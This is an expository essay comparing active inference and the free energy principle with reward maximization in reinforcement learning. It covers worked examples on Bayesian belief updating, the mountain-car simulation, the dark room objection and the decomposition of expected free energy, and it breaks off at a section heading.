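# Active inference and reward maximization as rival accounts of intelligent behavior

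## What do the two theories say, and where do they conflict?

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his collaborators built it on work that Friston began in the mid-2000s. They hold that an intelligent agent carries a probabilistic model of its world, and that it acts both to learn about that world and to bring about the observations its model marks as preferred. The standard account in artificial intelligence is that an intelligent agent acts to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward is a number attached to a state or outcome. Supporters of both accounts apply them to animals as well as machines and hope to derive perception, planning and curiosity from a single quantity, but they disagree about which quantity that is.

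### Reward maximization

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents can learn to maximize reward. Its simplest setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, which the agent can see. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule that picks the action. The return is the sum of the rewards from time t onward:

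G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

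Luck affects the return, so the agent maximizes its expectation. Write V*(s) for the expected return from state s under the best policy. The Bellman equation says that the value of a state is the reward for the best action there, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads on average:

V*(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }

This turns a search over whole futures into a series of one-step choices. In a corridor where stepping through the door at the end gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, with γ = 0.9, the spot beside the door has value 1, the spot before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. An agent that knows these values only has to step toward the larger one. If it doesn't know them, it can estimate them from experience, and much of reinforcement learning is about how to do that well.

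In most interesting problems, the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from observations that depend on it. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent carries a belief from step to step, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives an example that applies to both theories. One patient in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 95% of the sick and 15% of the healthy. The probability of being sick and testing positive is 0.0095, and the probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.1485, so the total probability of a positive test is 0.158. After a positive test, the belief that the patient is sick should be 0.0095/0.158, or about 6%.

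We can add rewards to the example: 20 for treating a sick patient, −1 for treating a healthy one, and 0 for doing nothing. Without a test, treatment has an expected reward of 20 × 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.79, so a reward maximizer does not treat. After a positive test, the expected reward is about 20 × 0.06 − 0.94 = 0.26, so it treats. Positive results come up 15.8% of the time, so the option to test first adds about 0.04 to the expected reward. The agent will order the test whenever the penalty for testing is smaller than that. A reward maximizer therefore does seek information, but only when it expects the information to increase its reward by more than the penalty for getting it.

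That is how the Bayes-optimal policy behaves, meaning the policy that maximizes expected reward in a POMDP given the agent's prior and correct updating of its beliefs. Actual programs rarely compute it. Murphy describes the computation as wildly intractable and lists the usual substitutes, such as treating the last few observations as if they were the state, or letting a neural network with memory summarize the past. Programs that use these substitutes typically do not plan to gather information, because they have no explicit representation of their own uncertainty. Programmers often make them explore in other ways, such as by having them take a random action a small fraction of the time. A comparison between active inference and "reinforcement learning" can therefore come out differently depending on whether "reinforcement learning" means the ideal policy or one of these programs.

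Two larger claims build on this framework. The first is the reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004 by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. It holds only for goals that meet certain requirements, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify completely. Some researchers in the field are uncomfortable with the hypothesis, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

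In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose, more boldly, that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving to maximize an agent's reward in its environment. They argue that a squirrel that only minimizes its hunger will need perception, memory, planning and some social cunning, and that many other rewards in an equally rich world would require much the same abilities.

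### Active inference

Active inference begins with perception, before any question of what to do. The agent has a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations o and hidden states s:

p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s)

In the medical example, p(s) is the 1% prevalence and p(o|s) gives the test's error rates. The surprisal of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. It depends on the observation and the model, not on whether anyone feels surprised. A positive test, with probability 0.158, has surprisal −ln 0.158 = 1.845, and a negative test, with probability 0.842, has surprisal 0.172. Entropy is the average surprisal, here 0.158 × 1.845 + 0.842 × 0.172 = 0.436, and it measures how unpredictable the observations are.

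One more quantity is necessary. The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

KL[q ‖ p] = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s)],

the average under q of the difference between the two log probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

To compute the surprisal of an observation, one has to add up p(o, s) over every possible hidden state. With two states this is trivial. With 80 unknown quantities that can each take ten values, as de Vries points out, the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms. The standard way around this is to give the agent an approximate belief q(s) and adjust it to make the following quantity, the variational free energy, as small as possible:

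F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

The agent can evaluate F without the impossible sum, because F calls only for the model and the agent's own belief. And F can never be lower than the surprisal. Since p(o, s) = p(s|o) p(o), two lines suffice:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o) = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

F ≥ −ln p(o), because a KL divergence is never negative.

F exceeds the surprisal by the divergence between the agent's belief q and the exact answer from Bayes' rule. Lowering F by changing q therefore moves the belief toward the exact answer, and F equals the surprisal when the belief matches that answer.

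For the patient with a positive test, an agent that holds sickness and health equally likely has

F = 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.0095) + 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1485) = 1.982 + 0.607 = 2.589.

Other beliefs give other values:

| Belief that the patient is sick | F | Excess over the surprisal of 1.845 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.320 | 2.475 |
| 50% | 2.589 | 0.744 |
| 1% | 1.879 | 0.034 |
| 6% (Bayes' rule) | 1.845 | 0.000 |

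The 95% row shows the belief of someone who mistakes the test's hit rate for the chance of illness. The 1% row shows the belief of someone who ignores the test, which is a much smaller error in this case.

F can also be written as KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]. The divergence from the prior is called complexity and E_q[ln p(o|s)] is called accuracy, so a belief with low F explains the observation without departing from the prior more than necessary. The name "free energy" comes from a similar formula in physics, but Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that F is a different quantity from the free energy of statistical mechanics. Machine learning researchers often use F with its sign reversed and call it the "evidence lower bound". A designer of reward maximizers can also use F to form beliefs in a POMDP,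 so the two theories do not conflict up to this point.

The conflict starts with action. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that revising a belief closes the gap between F and the surprisal but leaves the surprisal fixed, whereas acting can change the surprisal, because the agent's actions affect which observations it gets. Suppose an animal's model gives high probability to a body temperature near 37 °C. When the animal gets cold, working out why will lower F to the surprisal of being cold, but no further. If it moves into the sun, its next observations will be ones that its model makes probable.

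In this example, the model's probabilities describe both what the animal predicts and what it seeks. Active inference agents usually represent what they seek in a separate preference distribution, which gives high probability to the outcomes or states the agent is to bring about. Choosing an action means weighing observations that have not arrived yet, so F cannot score actions directly. Friston and his collaborators instead use a related score, the expected free energy, which is lower for actions that lead to preferred outcomes and for actions that yield information.

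### The free energy principle

Active inference is usually presented together with the free energy principle, a much more general claim that is easily confused with it. Friston claims that one can describe things that persist as minimizing variational free energy. He and his colleagues introduce the principle by asking, "if things exist, what must they do?" Many theories in biology address the reverse question of what things must do in order to exist.

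De Vries lists the assumptions about the thing that the argument requires. The thing and its surroundings change over time under a mixture of regular forces and random noise. Over the long run, the probability of finding them in any given state becomes fixed. A boundary called a Markov blanket separates inside from outside statistically, meaning that once the state of the boundary is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. For a single cell, Friston and colleagues take the membrane as the sensory part of the boundary and the protein filaments beneath it, which move the cell, as the active part.

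These assumptions imply that the inside and the active part of the boundary tend to drift back toward their more probable states, which are the ones with lower surprisal. Intuitively, a thing that lasts keeps returning to the states it is usually found in, and those are by definition its probable states. Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological", compare it to the principle of least action in physics, and say that as a mathematical statement it is not falsifiable. It yields a testable theory only when someone commits to a specific generative model for a specific creature.

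Describing the cell as holding beliefs, rather than just drifting toward probable states, requires a further step. One can map each of the cell's internal states to a probability distribution over what is outside, and then interpret the cell's dynamics as inference. De Vries, who argues for building robots on this basis, concedes that the dynamics do not require this interpretation.

For most of the comparison with reward maximization, active inference means a method for building agents. An engineer writes down a generative model and a preference distribution, and the program then updates its beliefs by lowering F and picks its actions using expected free energy. Some writers also use the name, confusingly, for the natural process that the principle describes. The mathematics differs between the two uses. In deriving the principle, Friston and colleagues define the belief as the exact conditional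 distribution, so the KL term is zero from the start and F equals the surprisal. In ordinary variational inference, as they note, changing the belief can reduce only the KL term.

A program that runs on expected free energy may therefore work well even if the free energy principle is an empty description of cells, and the principle being true of every cell would not show that such a program works well. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), a paper from within the field, similarly argues that free energy minimization alone does not produce goal-directed behavior, because a designer still has to supply a preference distribution suited to the environment.

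### Three questions in dispute

The two theories differ in which actions they recommend, which goals they can express, and what they take intelligence to be. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others. For example, two theories might recommend the same action in every situation and still explain differently why that action was intelligent.

A small example shows how the two theories could differ on actions. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) build a preference distribution from utilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. If two feeding sites have utilities 1 and 0, the distribution gives them 73% and 27%. An agent that maximizes reward spends all its time at the better site if it can, while an agent that tries to make its outcomes match the distribution spends about a quarter of its time at the worse one. Sajid and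 colleagues themselves soften this conflict. They say that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference distribution, or the other way round, and that some reinforcement learning algorithms also aim to match a target distribution. How much of the difference remains depends on details of the expected free energy.

The two theories might also disagree about whether to gather information. The reward maximizer in the medical example will order the test if doing so reduces its reward by no more than 0.04, but it will accept no reduction for a test that could not change the treatment. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) treats information gain as an objective in its own right in active inference, so an active inference agent might order even that test. De Vries draws the contrast a little too strongly in describing the objective as a function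 of states in standard reinforcement learning and a function of beliefs about states in active inference, since the Bayes-optimal policy in a POMDP also works from beliefs. The narrower difference is that an action's immediate expected reward is an average of rewards over the states the agent considers possible, while a measure of information gain is not.

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, show that minimizing expected free energy is a convex Markov decision process for policies that respond to what happens along the way. In such a problem, the agent optimizes a convex function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Ordinary reward maximization is the special case where that function is linear. If this is right, active inference is part of a slightly broader form of reinforcement learning, and the interesting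 question is how often the added generality changes what an agent does.

Writers on active inference disagree about whether it does without rewards. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes it as an alternative that works without explicit rewards or value functions. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* argues that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and notes that larger applications commonly give the agent the environment's reward as one more observation and mark high values of it as preferred. In those applications, the preferences do seem to act as a reward. But this doesn't settle whether every preference distribution has an equivalent reward, or whether any reward could express the goal of an agent that wants information for its own sake. The reward hypothesis covers all goals, so one clear counterexample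 would refute it.

The two camps disagree most about what intelligence is. Silver and colleagues define it as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they explicitly reject free energy minimization as a rival account. They argue that minimizing surprise may produce several of the abilities found in nature but does not give a general-purpose intelligence that can pursue many different goals in many different environments, so it may miss abilities such as the tactics needed to checkmate an opponent. Friston and colleagues treat the log probability of a state as its value, because the states a creature usually occupies are its probable ones. On their reading, reinforcement learning is one of several interpretations of a process that minimizes surprisal.

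The objection from Silver and colleagues is strong against the free energy principle alone, which gives no method for building a machine that plays chess. It is much weaker against active inference as a method, because an engineer can write a preference distribution that favors checkmate. But then the preference distribution supplies the goal, and defenders of active inference have to explain what minimizing free energy adds.

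## Why do Friston and his collaborators say that behavior needs no reward?

Friston and his collaborators drew on biology to claim that behavior needs no reward. They argued that an animal's goals are already contained in the fact that it stays alive. The claim seems odd if an engineer has to write down what an active inference agent prefers. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) sets out the argument and tries to support it with a simulated car that learns to climb a hill without a reward signal.

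### The argument from persistence

Living things are found in only a few of the states they could in principle be in. A fish is nearly always in water and doesn't survive long anywhere else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fish spends 90% of its time in deep water, 9% in the shallows and 1% stranded on a mudflat. The surprisals of these states are 0.11, 2.41 and 4.61, and their average, the entropy, is 0.36. A fish that drifted at random, spending equal time in each state, would have an entropy of 1.10. On this account, persisting means keeping the entropy low despite currents and tides that would otherwise raise it.

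Entropy describes a population of fish, or one fish observed on many occasions. Friston and colleagues assume that one fish, followed for long enough, divides its time among the states in the same proportions as the population. The entropy then equals the fish's long-run average surprisal, so the fish can keep entropy low by keeping surprisal low from moment to moment. It cannot compute surprisal directly, so it lowers the variational free energy F instead, by revising its beliefs and by changing what it senses.

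So the animal acts to get the observations it predicts. A fish whose model predicts deep water will sense something unpredicted when it enters the shallows, and swimming back out removes the discrepancy. Nothing in this description says that deep water is good. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, supply a definition of value to go with it, where m is the animal's model:

V(s) = ln p(s|m)

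The value of an observed state is the logarithm of its probability, which is the negative of its surprisal. Deep water has a value of −0.11 and the mudflat −4.61.

Friston and colleagues think this repairs a circularity in the standard account, in which optimal behavior maximizes value and value is whatever optimal behavior maximizes. Saying that someone reads a paper because reading it has high value explains nothing unless one can also say where the value came from. They trace priors to learning within a lifetime and natural selection over many lifetimes, and treat both as ways of fitting a model to evidence. The charge of circularity is fair against a biologist who infers a reward from an animal's behavior and then uses it to explain that behavior, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who writes the reward before observing what the program does.

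One weakness of the argument from persistence is that an animal could make its observations more predictable by closing its eyes, which would do nothing to keep it in the water. The 2009 paper acknowledges that low sensory entropy is not enough, and that the senses must also accurately reflect the animal's situation. It assumes that natural selection has ensured this.

A more serious problem is that common states need not be valuable ones. A Pacific salmon spawns once and then dies, so spawning is among the rarest things it does, yet evolution shaped the rest of its life around it. One can reply that p(s|m) is a probability under the salmon's model, which may give spawning a high probability at the right time of life. That seems reasonable, but then the probability no longer comes from counting how often salmon are in each state. The philosopher Colin Klein makes a related complaint in *What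 do predictive coders want?* (2018), where he argues that evolution requires organisms to reproduce as well as to exist, and that the free energy principle barely addresses reproduction.

### The car that expected to reach the top

The 2009 simulation uses a standard exercise from reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to park at the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to take it straight up. The car has to reverse up the opposite slope and use the momentum it gains coming back down. A reinforcement learning program typically has to learn by trial and error to drive away from the goal first.

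Friston and colleagues gave their car expectations instead of rewards. They first specified the distribution of positions and velocities they wanted, a bell curve centered on the parking spot at zero speed. Then they added artificial forces to the landscape that depended on the car's position and velocity, and tuned them by computer until the motion of a car with no driver would end up roughly matching that distribution. These forces carry a passive car away from the parking spot, up the other slope, and then to the top.

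Next, they put an untrained agent in the car and disconnected its controls. In each of 16 short trials, a random push moved the car and the forces brought it back. The agent knew about the pushes. It observed its position and velocity, with a little noise, and estimated the parameters of the equations governing its motion. By the end, it expected the forces to bring it to the parking spot.

For the test, they removed the artificial forces, froze the agent's learning and connected the controls. The agent still predicted the kind of motion it had learned. Whenever gravity moved the car differently, its sensed position and velocity departed from the prediction, and the controls acted to cancel the difference. The car backed up the left slope, ran down, climbed the right one, and then pushed gently to keep from sliding back. A simulated wind had very little effect on its path.

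The result depended on how firmly the agent held its expectations. Precision, the inverse of the variance that the agent assigns to a prediction, measures this firmness. With somewhat lower precision, the car rocked back and forth longer than necessary before climbing. When Friston and colleagues lowered the precision further, it rocked at the bottom and never climbed, and with still less it no longer worked against gravity. They compared the last stage to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease. They also suggested that dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists think signals errors in predicted reward, may signal precision instead.

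This car received no reward and had no value function. But its designers still had to work out how to get it up the hill, and they did so when they tuned the forces. Friston and colleagues raise this objection themselves and allow that it may be true. They reply that the agent need not optimize a policy, since "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent."

This shows that an agent can pursue a goal without representing it as a reward. But it is poor evidence that active inference learns faster than reinforcement learning, although Friston and his collaborators point out that the car needed only a few trials. Their agent started with 16 guided runs through the solution, which a reinforcement learning program does not normally get, and it also received the correct form of the equations of motion. A fairer comparison would be with a program that learns from demonstrations.

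The version in *What is value* omits the guided tours. The agent already knows the physics, and the designers state the goal explicitly, as a prior belief that the agent will be at the parking spot with zero velocity after 16 time steps. The agent treats its future pushes as hidden quantities, works out which ones would make that ending probable, carries out the first, and then repeats the calculation. The landscape has 1,024 combinations of position and velocity, and the agent can choose among five strengths of push. It reaches the goal in a single trial, again by moving away from it first. Friston and colleagues note that this prior has the same role as a cost function on the final state.

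### What the complete class theorem permits

The 2012 paper also gives a general method for removing rewards from any Markov decision process. The modeler computes the best policy, then gives an agent the prior belief that the world will move from state to state as it would under that policy. When the agent acts to make this belief true, it does what the best policy would have done. But the modeler has to solve the reward problem first to find that policy.

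Friston and colleagues link this replacement of cost functions by priors to the complete class theorem from statistical decision theory. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. As they state the theorem, any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function, and other pairs may produce the same decisions.

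The medical example from the previous section shows how the exchange works. The agent there believed that 1% of patients were sick, and received 20 for treating a sick patient and −1 for treating a healthy one. Its treatment decisions depend only on the prior odds of sickness multiplied by the ratio of the two rewards, (0.01/0.99) × 20 = 0.202. Any other agent with the same product will make the same decisions:

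| Prior probability of sickness | Reward for treating a sick patient | Reward for treating a healthy patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | −1 |
| 17% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.20 | −1 |

All three agents treat after a positive test and do nothing after a negative one. The 17% agent gives the two outcomes equal weight, so only its prior makes it cautious or bold. One could say that it treats patients because of its beliefs rather than its desires. But the 50% agent starts with no opinion about who is sick, so its behavior depends on its rewards instead. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either description. It also does not remove the cost function, since every row of the table has one and the definition of "admissible" assumes one.

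The agents also behave differently once they start to learn. The 17% agent expects 28% of tests to be positive, but only 16% are. If it kept records and corrected its prior, the prior would fall toward 1%, and with rewards of 1 and −1 it would stop treating even people who test positive. The first agent could keep the same records and go on treating people as before. An agent whose goals are stored in its beliefs can therefore lose those goals by learning, unless something prevents the evidence from changing those beliefs.

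Friston and colleagues also claim that priors can specify behavior that no value function can. Their examples are walking and handwriting, in which the body goes through cycles. If an agent always moves to states of higher value, it can never return to where it started. This is right if value works that way, but in the standard setting a reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Consider a ring of four positions with a reward of 1 for every clockwise step. All four positions have the same value, and a reward maximizer will circle forever.

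### The claim as Friston puts it now

Friston's recent statements are more moderate. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) divide expected free energy into two parts, value and expected information gain. They define value as the log of the probability that the agent's prior preferences assign to an outcome, and cost as its negative. For the two feeding sites of the previous section, preferences of 73% and 27% give values of −0.31 and −1.31. These differ by 1, as the original utilities did, so value in this sense looks a lot like reward with a constant subtracted.

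The 2025 paper criticizes reinforcement learning mostly for how it treats information. It argues that an agent's uncertainty belongs to its beliefs, so no function of states alone can direct the agent to reduce it. It also argues that a fixed mapping from observations to actions cannot capture curiosity, because what is worth finding out changes as the agent learns. It aims these criticisms mainly at model-free reinforcement learning, in which programs learn which actions lead to reward without building a model of the world. In 2009, Friston and colleagues made a broader criticism, questioning the need for reinforcement learning or control theory at all and describing rewards as merely sensory states that an animal visits often.

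Friston and colleagues still hold the underlying idea. The 2025 paper continues to call preferred outcomes "prior beliefs", which raises the question of whether wanting something could be a way of predicting it.

### The dark room

When Friston's friends and colleagues first heard the theory, they apparently always objected that an agent that only avoids surprisal could succeed by finding a dark, silent room and staying there, since nothing in the room would contradict its predictions. In their 2009 paper, Friston and his collaborators reply that this is a good description of going to bed, but that nobody can keep it up for long, because dehydration or low blood sugar will sooner or later produce surprising states.

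That reply is insufficient. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote Klein's answer to it: someone lying in the dark could perfectly predict the course of their hunger, and even their death. If their only aim were to avoid prediction error, hunger they had correctly predicted would give them no reason to get up.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) gives a fuller answer as a conversation in which Karl Friston plays a physicist, Christopher Thornton an information theorist and Andy Clark a philosopher. Thornton presents the problem as a dilemma. If agents want sensory data with little variation, they should all sit in the dark. If each agent may interpret its data through any model it likes, they don't have to sit in the dark, but then almost any behavior will count as avoiding surprise.

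Friston answers that surprisal only exists relative to a model. Permanent darkness has low entropy, but it can still have high average surprisal for a creature that expects something else. Suppose a creature expects one hour in three to be dark. A dark hour then has a surprisal of 1.10 and a light hour 0.41. In permanent darkness the creature's observations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but every hour has a surprisal of 1.10, and the creature should leave to lower its average surprisal.

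If the creature judged each hour separately, permanent light would surprise it least, at 0.41 an hour, compared with an average of 0.64 for the mixture of light and dark it expects. An ordinary day is the least surprising option only if the model also predicts the alternation of light and dark, so that a twentieth consecutive hour of light is itself improbable. Friston, Thornton and Clark allow for this in their dialogue, where Friston says that evolution in a changing world will select models that themselves predict wandering from state to state. He adds that dark-room agents do exist, since some animals have evolved to live in caves.

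Thornton is not satisfied, and illustrates why with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium. All four minimize surprise and receive an image with a pink blob in the corner. The first expects images with the crisp edges of solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob. The second finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third finds untextured color improbable and wanders off until it discovers a tartan flag in a back room. The last understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Minimizing surprise is consistent with all four behaviors, so the principle can't predict what a robot will do until someone specifies the robot's model.

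Friston replies that evolution, or a robot designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy for its environment. Clark, who is more sympathetic than Thornton, objects that one must first specify the environment and the period, and he does not see what in the theory determines either. Friston thinks the theory does, because the only job is to keep free energy low for as long as possible.

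The appeal to models does rule out the dark room as a simple counterexample, and defenders still rely on this reply. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) gives it to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who repeats the objection in a recent book. But the reply works by putting the creature's way of life into its model, so the model's contents explain why people leave dark rooms. Reward theories are in a similar position, because saying that people find dark rooms unrewarding is no more informative than saying that they do not expect to stay in them.

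Sun and Firestone make this point against predictive processing, the wider family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to minimize errors in its predictions. They compare the appeal to self-prediction with B. F. Skinner's appeal to self-reinforcement. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behavior, so he said that people who talk to themselves with nobody around to reward them are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected, in a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, that appeals of this kind explain nothing. Sun and Firestone draw the lesson that self-reinforcement is either false or trivially true of any behavior. They think the same holds for "we leave because we predict that we will leave."

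In one of two replies, *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argued that an agent which minimizes error over a long future has to explore now, because learning about the world will improve its later predictions. Such an agent would leave the room without any special prediction about rooms. Sun and Firestone had already doubted that all human motives come down to useful exploration. In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), they added the case of a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime, which can hardly be for the sake of better predictions.

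In the other reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say that agents like us make optimistic predictions. The body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and the resulting error drives the search for food. This answers Klein's point about hunger, because the agent does not adjust its predictions to the coming starvation.

Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a better-equipped room, with a drip to supply nutrients and a thermostat to keep the temperature right. Every prediction about the body would come true there, and people would still want to leave. The optimistic predictions might also cover friends and hikes, but then Sun and Firestone ask what makes those predictions optimistic. A day of solitary meditation is an optimistic forecast for an ascetic and a gloomy one for someone hoping for a party. It seems we can't tell which predictions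 are optimistic without already knowing what the person wants.

### Can a prediction do the work of a desire?

Actions are traditionally explained by combining a belief with a desire. Someone drinks water because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. Beliefs and desires differ in what she should change when they don't match the world. When her glass is empty, she should correct any belief that it is full, but if she wants it full, she should fill it.

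Clark treats desires as predictions. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, he describes a person's desire for a glass of water as a prediction that they are drinking it, which generates error until they do. But the error would also vanish if the person stopped making the prediction, which is often easier than finding water. So the theory has to explain why thirsty people look for water instead of dropping the prediction.

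Sun and Firestone consider a suggestion from Yon and colleagues, who compare the brain to a stubborn scientist, that some predictions may resist revision whatever the evidence. They then give Klein's reasons for doubting that this helps. People who learn that the water is unsafe, or who are fasting or on hunger strike, do stop predicting that they will drink. The prediction could include these exceptions, but it is hard to see how they would be added if the prediction cannot be revised. A long enough list of exceptions would also just describe what people do, without causing them to do it.

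Protecting a prediction can keep an agent from detecting changes in its environment, as happened with the 2009 car. Its designers froze its learning before the test, so it could not learn that the helpful forces had gone. Perhaps the expectation would have survived further learning, because the car's own actions kept producing the motion it predicted, but the simulation did not test this. Friston and colleagues report that the agent did not perceive the wind when it blew, because it had not expected any and its controls canceled the effects. A human driver can notice the wind and still want to reach the top. Klein relays another philosopher's related worry that, if perception is simply the brain's best current prediction, an agent that predicts its goal will move because it hallucinates having arrived. Klein calls this absurd and notes that predicting actions instead of goal states would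 avoid it.

Clark, Van de Cruys and Friston answer by appealing to precision. On their view, goals and beliefs are the same kind of state, and the more precision an agent gives a prediction, the more it tends to act on it rather than revise it. They call this adjustment between mind and world "a constant negotiation". Precise predictions about sensations from the muscles and joints are the ones that directly move the body. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than signals from the stomach. A child who sees herself as a math whiz and then finds that she isn't may revise the expectation, so that what had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief.

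This mechanism is real, and the car that stopped climbing when its precision fell demonstrates part of it. But precision also measures confidence, and people can be confident of things they don't want. Sun and Firestone describe someone who predicts, before an evening out, that she will drink too much, because she knows herself. So she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. On the simplest reading of the theory, her confident prediction should make her drink more, and her friends should encourage her, since they now expect it too.

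A defender of active inference could say that her forecast about the evening is separate from her predictions about her own movements, and that only her predictions about movement drive action. That may well be correct, but it doesn't explain why she predicts that she will leave the cash at home. The natural explanation is that she would rather stay sober.

Active inference programs can avoid this problem by separating predictions from preferences. In the 2025 formulation, the agent has one distribution over the outcomes it predicts under a given plan and another over the outcomes it prefers. New observations change the first, and the agent scores its plans against the second. Such an agent can predict a bad evening, prefer a good one, and choose the plan that brings its predictions closer to its preferences. The two distributions play the roles of belief and desire in the traditional account,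 although Friston and colleagues call the second a prior belief.

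## How does an agent choose by minimizing expected free energy?

An agent that keeps its predictions separate from its preferences needs a way to compare them. Active inference programs do this by calculating each plan's expected free energy, a number that is lower for better plans. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "left, left, forward". Papers on active inference usually call it a policy, although the actions do not change in response to what happens along the way.

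### The cycle of inference and action

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes the standard procedure. The agent receives an observation and infers the state of the world by minimizing variational free energy. For each possible plan, it predicts the states it would reach and what it would observe there. It then calculates the expected free energy of each future time step up to some horizon and adds these up to get the plan's total, G, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) explains. The agent performs the first action of a plan with a low total, receives a new observation, and starts again.

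The agent converts the totals into probabilities. Writing u for a plan,

q(u) ∝ exp(−G(u)),

so a plan whose total is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. Some programs pick a plan at random with these probabilities, and others take the most probable one. In *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, the exponent becomes −G − F once the agent has perceptual evidence, where F is the variational free energy under that plan. Plans that fit the evidence badly then become less probable.

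Scoring every plan quickly comes to require a lot of computation. With five actions and ten time steps, there are 5¹⁰ plans, or almost ten million. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that programs of this kind can evaluate only a fairly small number of plans, which someone has to specify in advance.

### The formula and its two readings

Let q(s|u) be the agent's prediction of the hidden states under plan u, let q(o|u) be its prediction of the observations, and let p̃ be its preference distribution. For a single time step, the expected free energy is

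G(u) = E_q[ln q(s|u) − ln p̃(o, s)],

where the average runs over the states and observations that the agent predicts.

The expected free energy resembles the variational free energy, F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)], but the agent averages over observations because they have not arrived yet, and a preference distribution replaces the generative model. The resemblance alone does not justify these changes. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, object that papers often use the same symbol for what the agent predicts and what it prefers. This can hide inconsistencies, because learning usually changes only the predictions.

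A designer often specifies only which observations the agent prefers, p̃(o), but the formula needs a joint distribution over observations and states. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, fill the gap with the belief that the agent would hold after making the observation:

p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) q(s|o, u)

Substituting this into the formula gives

G(u) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[ln q(s|o, u) − ln q(s|u)].

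The average E_q[ln p̃(o)] is the pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. The other average, the epistemic value, is the expected KL divergence of the agent's belief after the observation from its belief before. It measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. Both values have a minus sign in G, so minimizing G maximizes their sum.

The other common reading comes from Bayes' rule, according to which q(s|o, u)/q(s|u) = p(o|s)/q(o|u). With H for entropy, the epistemic value becomes

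H[q(o|u)] − E_q[H[p(o|s)]].

The amount an agent expects to learn from an observation, called its epistemic value, is the observation's unpredictability (entropy) minus the unpredictability that would remain if the agent already knew the state. In the medical example, the test result has an entropy of 0.436. Because the test makes mistakes, the entropy would still average 0.420 for someone who knew whether the patient was sick. The test's epistemic value is therefore only 0.016.

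Combining the entropy of the observations with the pragmatic value then gives

G(u) = KL[q(o|u) ‖ p̃(o)] + E_q[H[p(o|s)]].

The KL divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The remaining term, called ambiguity, is high for plans that lead to states where observations are noisy. For example, an agent that minimizes ambiguity would rather search a well-lit room than a dark one.

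These two readings give the same number for every plan, but the first describes an agent that collects something like reward plus a bonus for information, while the second describes one that tries to make its observations match a distribution. When the agent is also uncertain about the parameters of its model, such as how often a sign is wrong, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* adds a term called novelty, which rewards learning about them.

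### Formulations that disagree

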